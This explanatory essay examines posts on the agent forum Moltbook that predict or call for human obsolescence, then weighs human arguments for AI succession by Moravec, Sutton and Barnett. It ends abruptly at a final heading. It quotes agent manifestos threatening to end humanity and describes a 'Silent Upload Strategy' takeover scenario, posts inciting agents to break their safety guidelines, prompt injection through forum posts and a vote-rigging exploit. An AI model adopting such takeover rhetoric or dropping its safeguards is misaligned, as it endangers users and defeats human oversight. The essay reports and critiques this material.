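# AI agents' predictions of human obsolescence and the human case for AI successors

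## Agent forums, successionism and accelerationism

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with tools and memory so that it can act as well as answer. Its operator is the person who sets it up and runs it. Within days of the forum's launch on 28 January 2026, posts appeared there saying that humans were finished and that machines would replace them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found the line "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans" in 118 posts. Some humans had argued along related lines for decades. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a way of training software by reward), said in a 2023 talk that "we should not resist succession", meaning that AI would take over humanity's leading place. Judging whether the agents'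 posts add anything to the case human writers had already made requires some knowledge of how an agent comes to write a post.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht made Moltbook with the help of his own agent. According to *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, he bought a new computer for the agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg after the head of Meta, and described to it a site like Reddit where only agents could post directly. Schlicht has said that he did not write any of the code. Agents start threads in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote on them. People may read everything, but the rules bar them from taking part.

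Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the operator's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps, files and a web browser. It has no model of its own, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models that operators plug in. OpenClaw is not mainly a tool for posting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) that the agent that writes on Moltbook may also draft its operator's messages and work through the operator's files.

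Moltbook's registration count is a poor guide to who was posting. On 2 February the site showed about 1.6 million registered agents, but Luo and colleagues found that only 20,894 of them, a little over 1%, had ever posted. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the registrations. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts, according to Huamani's Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026).

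Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought the forum, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its Superintelligence Labs, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. NDTV's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Network Moltbook That Sam Altman Once Mocked* quotes a statement in which a Meta spokesperson praised the "always-on directory" through which agents connect.

Moltbook is still active, but the talk that made it famous largely dates from its first weeks. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2 October 2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified link to a human. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase. Posts with words about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% of the sample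 to 1.1%, while posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

### How a post is produced

A language model writes by continuing the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. Training determines how it tends to continue that text. Anything else that influences a post has to reach the model as text in the window, so tracing a post's origins means finding out what was in the window and who put it there.

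AI companies train their models on vast amounts of human writing, including Reddit threads and science fiction, and this shapes what agents post. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies generative AI, told Huamani that an agent told only to go and post something will produce what "looks very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes". Training can also make a model favour certain subjects. Platformer relays the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that Claude tends to spiral into talk of consciousness and the nature of existence when it converses with copies of itself. With many Claude agents on one forum, some of that talk was likely even if no operator asked for it.

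An operator can shape an agent's words most directly through SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) records that the file's template includes lines such as "be genuinely helpful" and "have opinions". An operator can keep these lines or replace them with a persona that despises humanity. OpenClaw combines the file with other settings into the system prompt, the text that the model receives at every call. These files stay on the operator's machine, so a Moltbook reader who sees an obsolescence post (an agent's post saying that AI is superseding humans, or will, or should) can't check whether a line in SOUL.md prompted it.

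Operators also shape their agents unintentionally. OpenClaw keeps a running conversation with its operator, which Luo and colleagues say can accumulate the topics the operator raises, the style of the instructions, the feedback on drafts and the kinds of task. With permission, the agent can also draw on documents, notes and spreadsheets. An operator who often discusses the end of the human era with an agent has given it material for posts, whatever SOUL.md contains. It is less clear how much of this the agent retains when it next posts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes memory files that build up across sessions, whereas *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement, since memory files are optional in OpenClaw.

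The platform may begin to influence an agent's posts when the agent joins. The operator sends the agent a link to SKILL.md, Moltbook's file of instructions, as the software developer Simon Willison explained in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The agent registers an account and sends back a link that the operator uses to claim it. Besides commands for posting and voting, the file contains encouragement ("communities need participation to thrive") and ideas for posts, such as "share something you helped your human with today". Li traces the agents' habit of writing about "my human" to that wording. Only 2.46% of the 226,938 posts he examined plainly followed the suggestions, although a search for set patterns will miss looser borrowing. Small details in the instructions may matter too. Every example post in the archived copies of the file that Zerhoudi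 and colleagues collected was addressed to the submolt "general", which received 63.4% of all posts.

OpenClaw activates the agent with a heartbeat, a timer that puts a prompt into the agent's session every 30 minutes by default. Moltbook originally instructed agents to visit every four hours or more, then changed this to every half hour on 5 February. On each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Nobody has to request the particular post. But somebody wrote the checklist, and whoever controls the site can change it for every agent that follows it, which worried Willison from the start.

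Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six revisions of Moltbook's instructions. After one revision, around 1 March, added the rule "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, though the researchers had only four days of data after the change. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same through all six revisions, which the researchers attributed to the models. This suggests that the platform influences when and how often agents post more than how they write. Operators can also override the platform's routine. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote their own seven-step checklist for their agents and woke them every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions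 each in a week.

Posts that an agent reads in the feed enter the same context window as its operator's instructions, so one agent's announcement that humanity is over can influence the next agent's post. Agents mostly meet by chance. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and under 1% through mentions. Posts can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the hope that agents will follow them as commands. TechRadar reports that two groups of security researchers identified Moltbook as a channel for such attacks.

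The model then writes a title and a body, and the software sends them to Moltbook with the name of a submolt. Since February, the site may first require the agent to solve a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person in a hurry. As Exame notes, solving it does not show that the agent acted without human supervision. The operator may still have chosen the subject.

Some posts bypassed this process. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of its documentation, Moltbook gives people no way to write posts themselves. But a badly configured database exposed the agents' access keys in the first days, and Huamani reports that Nagli could pose as any agent and edit any existing post. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset the keys, which closed the hole but could not stop operators from dictating posts to their own agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence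 Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on a topic that a human had chosen. He also found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Researchers have since tried to measure how much operators contributed, using the timing of posts and the operators' own Twitter accounts, but readers cannot tell who wrote a given post by looking at it.

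### Succession, successionism and accelerationism

Succession means that AI takes humanity's place as the dominant or the only intelligent life. Humans might die out, or they might live on in a world that machines run. Successionism is the view that succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. Sutton's sentence is successionist in the second sense, even without the rest of his talk.

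Accelerationism is the view that people should develop technology faster, and it leaves open what the technology is for. One accelerationist may want new medicines and cheap energy sooner, expect people to stay in charge, and regard succession as a catastrophe. Another may want speed because it brings succession closer. A successionist who thinks that worthy successors will be hard to build also has a reason to favour delay.

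Posts about the end of humanity also differ in whether they predict it, endorse it or threaten it. An agent can predict the end of humanity without plotting to cause it, although the headline on Huamani's report described agents that "plot to overthrow humans". "By 2100 machines will run the world and there will be no people in it" is a forecast. "The world would be better with machines in our place" is an endorsement. "We are going to get rid of you" is a threat, because the speaker promises to do it.

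Forecasts, endorsements and threats call for different replies. A forecast is right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, and many people who predict human obsolescence are alarmed by it. Stewart told Huamani that the AI industry's explicit goal is to build agents that can do anything a human can do, but better. He was not recommending that goal. An endorsement of succession depends on a view of what is valuable, and someone can endorse it while thinking it unlikely. The reply to a threat, such as the manifesto that circulated as "Total Purge", depends on whether the speaker has any plans and could carry them out. A reader cannot assume either when the text may have been prompted by a timer and a personality file.

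Many posts are hard to classify. The phrase "No more humans" has no verb and appears next to a request for karma, the score that agents earn from votes. It might express a wish for a world without people, or it might just be a slogan for collecting upvotes. Li treats it as spam.

### Three accounts of the posts

There are three possible explanations for the obsolescence posts. Agents may be reproducing their training text, which is full of people imagining and arguing for the end of human dominance. They may be echoing their operators, who supply the views through SOUL.md, direct prompts or months of ordinary use. Or they may be adding something new, such as a claim or an argument that neither the training text nor the operator provided, perhaps as a result of reading one another.

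These explanations can all be true of a single post. Suppose an operator writes "be provocative about AI" in SOUL.md. The model writes in the style of the many robot uprising stories in its training text. The agent then takes an argument from a post in that hour's feed and extends it a step further than anyone had. No single explanation would account for the result, and the useful question is how much each one explains across all the posts.

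## What agents have posted about the end of human dominance

The best-known posts about human obsolescence appeared in Moltbook's first days, and they differed more than the headlines suggested. One agent promised to end the age of humans immediately, while another advised waiting because machines still needed people to keep the power on. Some of the most popular posts were mainly about disobeying orders and may not have predicted human obsolescence.

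### The posts by "evil"

By 31 January 2026 an agent with the username "evil" had posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". *Moltbook*, a report on the forum by the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, includes a summary from X that lists the manifesto's four articles as "The Human Plague", "Shatter The Cage", "The Final Deletion" and "The World of Steel". The agent called humans "a failure" and "made of rot and greed". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard quotes further lines in which the agent accused humans of using AI as slaves and announced that agents were "the new gods". The agent also wrote, "The age of humans is a nightmare that we will end now."

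That sentence is a threat, since the agent promises that it and others will act and gives a time. It is also an endorsement, because calling something a nightmare implies that its end is welcome. It is a weak forecast, because the accusations are reasons for wanting people gone, and the quoted lines don't explain how programs on a forum would remove them.

Readers have disagreed about what the agent was threatening. The Express Tribune read the manifesto as a call for human extinction. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a paper covering the forum's first nine days, describes it as calling for the "total deletion" of human influence, which people could in principle survive.

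Some agents objected. One replied that the manifesto had "edgy teenage energy" and pointed out in capitals that humans had created the agents. Zhang and colleagues write that 17% of responses treated the manifesto as a legitimate philosophical position. They give the same figure for responses to all the posts they classed as attacks, so it may not be a separate count for the manifesto. Of the responses to those posts, 7.5% were warnings or reports, and 4.9% complied with the post.

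Pollack's *Botwatch*, a blog post from the start of February, reproduces the full text of "The Silicon Zoo", apparently by the same agent. The agent tells its readers that Moltbook is a "high-tech zoo" where humans watch them through one-way glass and share screenshots of their struggles. It claims that humans want agents to discuss the "hard problem" of consciousness (the puzzle of why there is any experience at all) to keep them busy "instead of calculating their end". It finishes by calling on agents to stop performing for their observers.

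In this post, an agent makes a forecast, an endorsement and a threat within a few lines. It forecasts the end of carbon-based life, humans included, when it calls agents "the inevitable end of the carbon era", and it endorses that end when it calls agents "the cure to their biological rot". The threat, "To 'destroy' is merely to 'delete' the spectators", is vaguer, because the agent had just asked only that agents be free of humans, and they could have that on a forum without a human audience.

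"The Silicon Zoo" starts with a better argument than the manifesto, because people really were reading the forum for entertainment and sharing what they found. But being watched is a reason to want privacy, and the agent doesn't explain how it leads to the end of humanity. The agent also admits that humans "hold the power cord", without explaining why their end would still be inevitable. It calls on other agents to wake up and bring that end about, which they wouldn't need to do if it were inevitable.

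### The year 2047

On 7 February the New York Post ran a story headlined "AI bots predict machines will dominate humanity by 2047". News sites in several countries retold it, including Bulgaria's Vesti.bg in *AI доминация през 2047*. The passages these sites quote do not fully support the headline.

Two posts mention the year 2047. "The Hard Truth About Autonomous Swarms", posted on 31 January, said that real autonomy in the era of 2047 would include "Differential Trust". Dong-Ilbo's *2047년 기계가 인간 지배”…AI 전용 SNS ‘몰트북’ 반복 글 ‘의미심장’* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, takes this to mean that agents would filter human commands by how far they trusted them. That is a forecast of more independent machines, but people might still be in charge of most things. In the other post, "The Flesh Protocol", the first agent moves into a biological body by 2047. An agent wrote it as part of a fiction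 project, so it need not be a forecast.

The menacing part of the story came from an agent called Cybercassi, which described a "Silent Upload Strategy" in which machines take over without starting a war. The New York Post's abridged version reads, "We arrive . . . as appliances and wake up as overlords". None of the passages that news sites quote from Cybercassi includes a year, so the prediction that machines will rule by 2047 seems to combine Cybercassi's takeover scenario with a date from another agent.

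Cybercassi also gave the fullest reasons of any agent in these reports, and Newsbomb's Greek article *Σκοτεινές συζητήσεις των AI bots* has the longest version of them. Cybercassi wrote that biological beings are inefficient, messy and illogical, but that for now nothing else can maintain the electricity grid and manufacture the silicon that agents run on, so the end of the world would be bad for AI too. It said agents should wait for the robots that Tesla, Unitree and Boston Dynamics are building. Once agents can reliably transfer themselves into those machines, it predicted, they will move from the server room to the street, do their own repairs and no longer need people for maintenance.

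At least some of this comes from a post titled "NUCLEAR WAR", and the rest probably does too. If so, the title is misleading, since Cybercassi's reasoning counts against destroying the world while machines still depend on people. The post is both a forecast (the strategy's name includes the word "inevitable") and a threat of later action.

The first premise is correct, since people do run the grid and the chip factories. The later steps are weaker. Even if robots could replace their own parts, machines would still be far from running an economy that could make those parts. Chips require mines, chemical plants and very precise machinery as well as manual work. In the quoted passages, Cybercassi also doesn't explain why machines that no longer needed people would want to rule them. But Cybercassi does identify an observable change that would have to happen before succession was possible, which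 the manifesto does not.

24sata's *Jezivo proročanstvo umjetne inteligencije*, a Croatian article, traces the agents' year, 2047, to Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, who predicted in 2017 that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 in thirty years. The year also appears in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in early 2024, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Neither was a prediction that machines would rule.

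Newsbeast's *Όλοι μιλούσαν για το τέλος το 2047* reports that the New York Post, the day after its first story, attributed the talk of 2047 to people posing as machines. The newspaper's evidence concerned other posts, including one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared and that a human turned out to have written. This makes human involvement in the 2047 posts more likely but does not prove it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, warned readers not to take the agents at their word. He said that he could not imagine them taking over the world at present, but that models would never again be this stupid.

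### Calls to break free

Zhang and colleagues report that the agent EnronEnjoyer used the language of liberation in "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" to encourage other agents to question and break their safety guidelines. They class the post as social engineering (manipulating someone into doing what an attacker wants) and suggest that it escaped moderation because it read as philosophy. "Awakening to Autonomy", by SlimeZone, and a post by MilkMan with a Chinese title meaning "Path to Autonomy" are in the same class. These three accounts were the second, third and fourth most active on the forum, so it is important to know who ran them.

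A call to break free of human control is about the end of human dominance in the sense that it demands that people stop giving agents orders. It need not claim that people will die out or that machines would run the world better. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, "Awakening Code" fits the label of incitement better than forecast, endorsement or threat. Incitement may still be the more practical danger, because an agent that drops its safety guidelines can do harm on its operator's computer right away, whether or not it has any view on the future of humanity. 24sata quotes an agent that combines the call to escape with the zoo theme, asking other agents whether they are building a way out or merely collecting karma in an aquarium.

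Some other posts are ordinary jokes that express contempt for people and make no predictions. *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, an article by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites a thread called "ROAST THE HUMANS: Machine-Only Comedy Night" that invited agents to "roast the meat sacks". Vesti.bg mentions a screenshot of an agent asking how to sell its human.

Journalists and bloggers picked out most of these posts because they were alarming or funny. They would have had less reason to quote an agent that argued politely that machines might make good successors, so the famous examples probably make obsolescence posts as a whole look more hostile than they were. Cybercassi wrote of overlords but in a practical tone, which is the closest any of these posts comes to a calm argument.

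### How common such posts are

Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February for words associated with ten social themes. They counted 646 posts (0.47%) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human. They describe the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical.

Zhang and colleagues counted keywords, and they acknowledge that this method can find too many cases or too few. Keywords cannot distinguish an agent that calls humans a plague from one that quotes the phrase to object to it. The count also measures hostility to people, which is different from predicting their replacement. The comedy night was hostile, but no one has reported a prediction from it. A polite post calling machines humanity's rightful heirs would predict and endorse replacement, yet might use none of the hostile words. So 0.47% is an estimate of how often agents were rude about humans,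 including in satire. The share of posts about obsolescence could be lower, if most of the 646 were jokes and insults, or higher, if many agents made the case politely.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also ran a narrower search for seven kinds of attack, including anti-human rhetoric, and found 15,915 cases in more than 480,000 posts and comments. Three other kinds made up 97.1% of these cases, leaving about 460 for anti-human rhetoric and the remaining three kinds combined, which suggests a similarly small number to the first count. This search also relied on set patterns of words, so it has some of the same gaps.

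According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an earlier study by Riegler and Gautam described "widespread anti-human sentiment" on Moltbook and gave the forum a "critical" risk rating. That study used 19,802 posts, about a seventh of the number that Zhang and colleagues later took from Riegler and Gautam's archive. Timing may explain some of the difference in findings, because posts sampled during a brief surge in attacks would overstate how common attacks usually were. Zhang and colleagues found that the average tone of posts, on a scale where higher is more positive, fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as new agents joined in large numbers. Attacks peaked at 20% of content on the second day before settling at around 4%.

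Jiang and colleagues labelled about 44,000 posts from 27 to 31 January by topic and by toxicity, a broad term for insulting or harmful language. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the toxicity concentrated in discussions of politics and economics. Like a keyword count, a toxicity label is a weak measure here, because it would include an insult in a dispute about money but might miss a mildly worded sentence about the end of the human species.

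Brach and colleagues measured the tone of about 232,000 posts from the first twelve days using two classifiers, which are models trained to sort text. The first graded each post from very negative to very positive. It rated 66.6% of posts neutral, 19.5% positive or very positive, and 13.9% negative or very negative. The second chose the top emotion in each post from 28 categories. Its most common choice after neutral was curiosity, at 10.4%. It chose anger for 63 posts and fear for 258. The researchers suggest that this reflects the agents' training, which discourages hostile language.

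The emotion figures are too unstable to support the conclusion that the forum had only 63 angry posts. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a different classifier, with seven categories, on English posts and comments up to 18 February. They found that fear accounted for 42.6% of the non-neutral text. The equivalent figure in *The Moltbook Files*, for posts alone, is about 0.4%. The inclusion of comments and the later end date can hardly explain a hundredfold gap. The choice of categories may explain much of it, because a classifier without categories for curiosity or confusion has few options besides fear for an agent's uneasy questions about its own existence.

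The topics of agents' posts are a more reliable guide than their emotional tone to how often agents discuss the end of human dominance. Dube and colleagues found that 28.0% of substantive posts were about science and technology, 22.8% were about economics and finance, and 10.3% were about philosophy and opinion, the category where talk of humanity's future fits best. They also sorted posts by what they referred to, and found that 62.9% concerned the outside world and 21.3% concerned AI itself. The remaining 16% or so covered both human society and relations between humans and AI, and most of those posts may not concern succession. Brach and colleagues grouped similar posts to identify topics. The sixteen most prominent included trading, payments, memory files, upvotes and a lobster-themed religion, but not the end of humanity.

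Evidence from after the first weeks is more limited. For *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) collected 3,050 posts and had an AI agent help with the preliminary analysis of their tone. They counted 248 of the posts, about 8%, as negative. Negative posts could include complaints about broken software as well as attacks on humans, so the figure is at most a rough upper limit on open hostility. Exame found that talk of consciousness and existence had shrunk to about 1% of its sample by the summer. This suggests that posts about human obsolescence became rarer too, though an agent can predict the end of human rule without mentioning consciousness or existence.

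### Scores and comments

Rare posts can still matter if many agents read and approve of them, and several of these posts had very high scores. Zhang and colleagues recorded the following figures.

| Post | Agent | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEAR WAR | Cybercassi | 730,718 | 1,023 |
| Awakening to Autonomy | SlimeZone | 730,708 | 1,533 |
| Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains | EnronEnjoyer | 719,000 | 3,457 |
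| Path to Autonomy | MilkMan | 585,886 | 563 |
| The Scoreboard is Fake | CircuitDreamer | 522 | 9,941 |
| THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE | evil | 190 | 2,966 |

The top scores cannot be a count of agents that read a post and liked it. At most 10,037 agents were active on the busiest day, and the leading post had more than seventy times that many votes. Registered accounts that never posted could have voted, but Nagli, the Wiz researcher, had shown that a single agent could create those in bulk. The two highest scores also differ by only ten votes, which looks more like the work of a script than a coincidence between two separate audiences.

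In "The Scoreboard is Fake", CircuitDreamer had explained how such a script could exploit a race condition in the voting system, a fault in which a server handling several requests at once accepts the next before registering the first. The post included working code that sent 50 votes simultaneously. In an exchange on the Import AI newsletter's site, an operator whose own agent had collected many upvotes attributed its success to Moltbook's poor engineering, and suspected that the same was true of other highly upvoted posts. His agent was a 2024 system built for a chat server, which he had connected to Moltbook with a script written by Claude. When Astral Codex Ten published *Best Of Moltbook* in the site's early days, the most upvoted post to date was still an account of a routine coding task.

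The inflated scores also affect one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings, that the platform amplifies hostile content. They base this on attack posts' mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts. But the four top posts in the table, all classed as attacks, have about 2.77 million points between them. They detected 15,915 attacks, many of which were comments. Even if all of them had been posts, those four would account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. If someone manufactured the votes for those four posts, the gap in the averages may be weak evidence of what agents preferred.

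Reported figures for the manifesto conflict. The Express Tribune reported tens of thousands of upvotes and a sparse discussion, while Zhang and colleagues list a score of 190 and nearly 3,000 comments. The comments could have been posted after the newspaper checked. To explain the much lower score, either Moltbook must have removed votes or the archive must have recorded the score and the comments at different times.

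Comments don't measure interest much better. More than half of those in Zhang and colleagues' data were exact copies of other comments, and a single text by the agent botcrong appeared 10,637 times. Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first one was 16 seconds. Disapproval is even harder to detect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote, and that 97.3% had no upvotes either.

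## The argument that AI succession cannot be prevented

Two agents on Moltbook called the end of human rule inevitable, but neither explained why nobody could prevent it. Human writers have tried to explain this since at least the 1980s. Some look forward to succession and others dread it. One well-known version of the argument is about jobs.

### Moravec's genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University treated evolution as a history of how living things pass on information. Early organisms passed on almost everything through their genes. Humans also pass on culture, which they keep in brains, libraries and computers, and which changes far faster than genes. Culture still depends on people, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Moravec expected machines to one day maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without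 help. He wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next.

He called this a genetic takeover. *Memetic Takeover*, an online essay, traces the term to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that Earth had already seen several such takeovers.

Later research supports the first half of Moravec's account. Nautilus reports that Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, believe culture has overtaken genes as the leading force in human evolution. But they are describing culture carried by people, which could outpace genes and still end once nobody was left who knew how to run a power station. The takeover depends on the second half of Moravec's account, in which machines maintain themselves. The agent Cybercassi set the same condition.

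In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec estimated when computers would match the human brain by comparing the retina with programs that detect edges and movement. The retina's million output cells each produce about ten results a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the brain. Since the cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to reach it in forty.

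Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, slightly ahead of Moravec's schedule, but nothing like human intelligence immediately followed. Moravec knew that hardware was not enough, and he expected the rest to come mainly from robotics. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) predicted general-purpose robots in factories and some homes by 2010, robots that learned from experience by 2020, and robots that reasoned like people by 2040. Instead, programs that could write and reason arrived before robots that could clean a kitchen. This order matters for the takeover because machines must also be able to do physical work to maintain and reproduce themselves.

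Moravec also thought that people could join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, until the patient's mind ran on a machine. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) complained that Moravec assumed that a mind is a kind of machine and that other machines can duplicate it. If that assumption was wrong, Leithauser argued, most of Moravec's projections were fantasies. This objection works better against the surgery than against the takeover, because machines could displace people by doing their work, whether or not the machines had inner lives or could hold a copy of anyone's mind.

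### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gave a shorter argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

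Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, but he used "succession" broadly. The successors could be AIs or "AI-enabled, augmented humans", and in the second case some descendants of today's people would still be in charge.

The second step is stronger than it needs to be. Developers can build a capable system by training it on data, without understanding how it works, and the third step would still follow. But if they built superintelligence that way, they would have less control over what it did with its power. Sutton told Patel that people will understand designed minds and can therefore change them. Patel worried about power going quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

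### The automation of labour

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the full automation of labour is inevitable. It claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that these will include AI that can do virtually every human job. It does not predict the end of humanity, and the benefits it lists, such as new cures and much longer lives, would go to living people. Even if the whole argument is correct, humans could still own the machines and live off the proceeds.

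Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from the history of invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs, who had irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Their argument about AI is based on productivity. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that machines that replace workers will beat tools that assist them in the long run.

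The double inventions are good evidence that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so these cases are weak evidence of what a determined ban could do. The Aztec comparison leaves out large differences, such as the Aztecs' lack of iron tools and wheeled vehicles, which fit poorly with the claim that societies develop the same things in the same order.

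The three men also have a commercial interest in their conclusion. Fortune reported that they were moving from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Their essay appears on the company's website and ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

### Bans and agreements

Even if Sutton's first step is true, people might still be able to agree to stop succession. Countries have made treaties without a world government, and such an agreement might need to include only the few countries that can build the most advanced AI.

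Barnett and colleagues respond to counterexamples. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job for nearly the same price. They concede that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one human generation. They think a fairer test is a technology that quickly offers something unique, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to prevent their spread. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. In the 1990s, American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

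The nuclear example is less clear than they suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, several others could build them and have chosen not to, and South Africa dismantled its own. Non-proliferation has partly succeeded in keeping the number of nuclear states small, though it has not produced a world without the bomb. Preventing succession may require stopping every developer, since a single one might be enough to bring it about.

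AI resembles encryption in one way, since anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them. Training a leading model is harder to hide than copying one. Barnett and colleagues themselves estimate that the computing power for a system like GPT-4 only became available around 2020. Because the chips are scarce and expensive, governments can count and restrict them, though this control would weaken as chips became cheaper.

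Their way of counting cases is also bound to make the record look bad for restraint. They say that a generation without cloning is little evidence of whether humanity can renounce a technology that offers large and immediate advantages. By that standard, a ban that has held counts for little because it could still fail later, while a failed ban counts against restraint at once. They also argue that any nation refusing AI will quickly fall far behind. This explains why no country would give it up alone, but it does not rule out the leading countries stopping together if each could check on the others.

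Their final position is more modest than the essay's title. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and claim only that people cannot do without it forever.

### Intelligence and power

The best precedent for Sutton's fourth step is humanity's power over other animals. Among people, the link between intelligence and power is much looser. The cleverest physicists do not command the nuclear arsenals, and Sutton remarked to Patel that most people have no say over who controls the atom bombs. People also get power from property, votes and the loyalty of others. Sutton did not explain in the interview how the most intelligent machines would gain power.

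Moravec expected machines to surpass people, but *Robots Inherit Human Minds* describes how people might keep control for a time. Around 2050, he thought, fully automated companies would produce nearly everything, and people would live on pensions funded by taxes on those companies. Only humans would vote. The companies would depend on human customers for their income, and their software would contain something like the whole of corporate law, so they would have no wish to cheat. If one company went wrong, the others would suppress it together. Moravec had few qualms about keeping "very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

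If Moravec's arrangement, in which humans keep control of the economy, is even possible, then superior intelligence is not enough for power. An AI also needs goals that power would serve and an opportunity to take it. But the arrangement requires engineers to give machines far smarter than themselves the right motives, and to keep doing so as the machines change. Moravec admitted that the robots would be "a moving target" and that the laws would need a period of tuning. He also did not think human control of the economy would be the final stage of history, since he expected machines eventually to convert physical nature into thought.

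### The long run and this century

Sutton said "eventually" and "over time" but put no date on any of his steps. Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks their company is a bad idea, wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that its founders believe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board) is relatively far off. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, and these forecasts are compatible with several more centuries of human rule.

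Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines would become as complex as people within the next century. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he said that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots". He based these dates on trends in computing and guesses about robotics, so someone who doubts those trends can accept that succession is inevitable and still think it is a thousand years away.

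Even if automation is inevitable, its timing matters a great deal to people alive now, just as curing a disease matters even though everyone eventually dies. A delay of fifty years would cover most of the remaining lives of today's adults, and it might give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI or to choose what kind of successor to build. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they expect the gains from automation to far exceed the drawbacks. That argument is separate from the claim that automation is inevitable, which does not by itself give anyone a reason to hurry.

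### The same forecast as a warning

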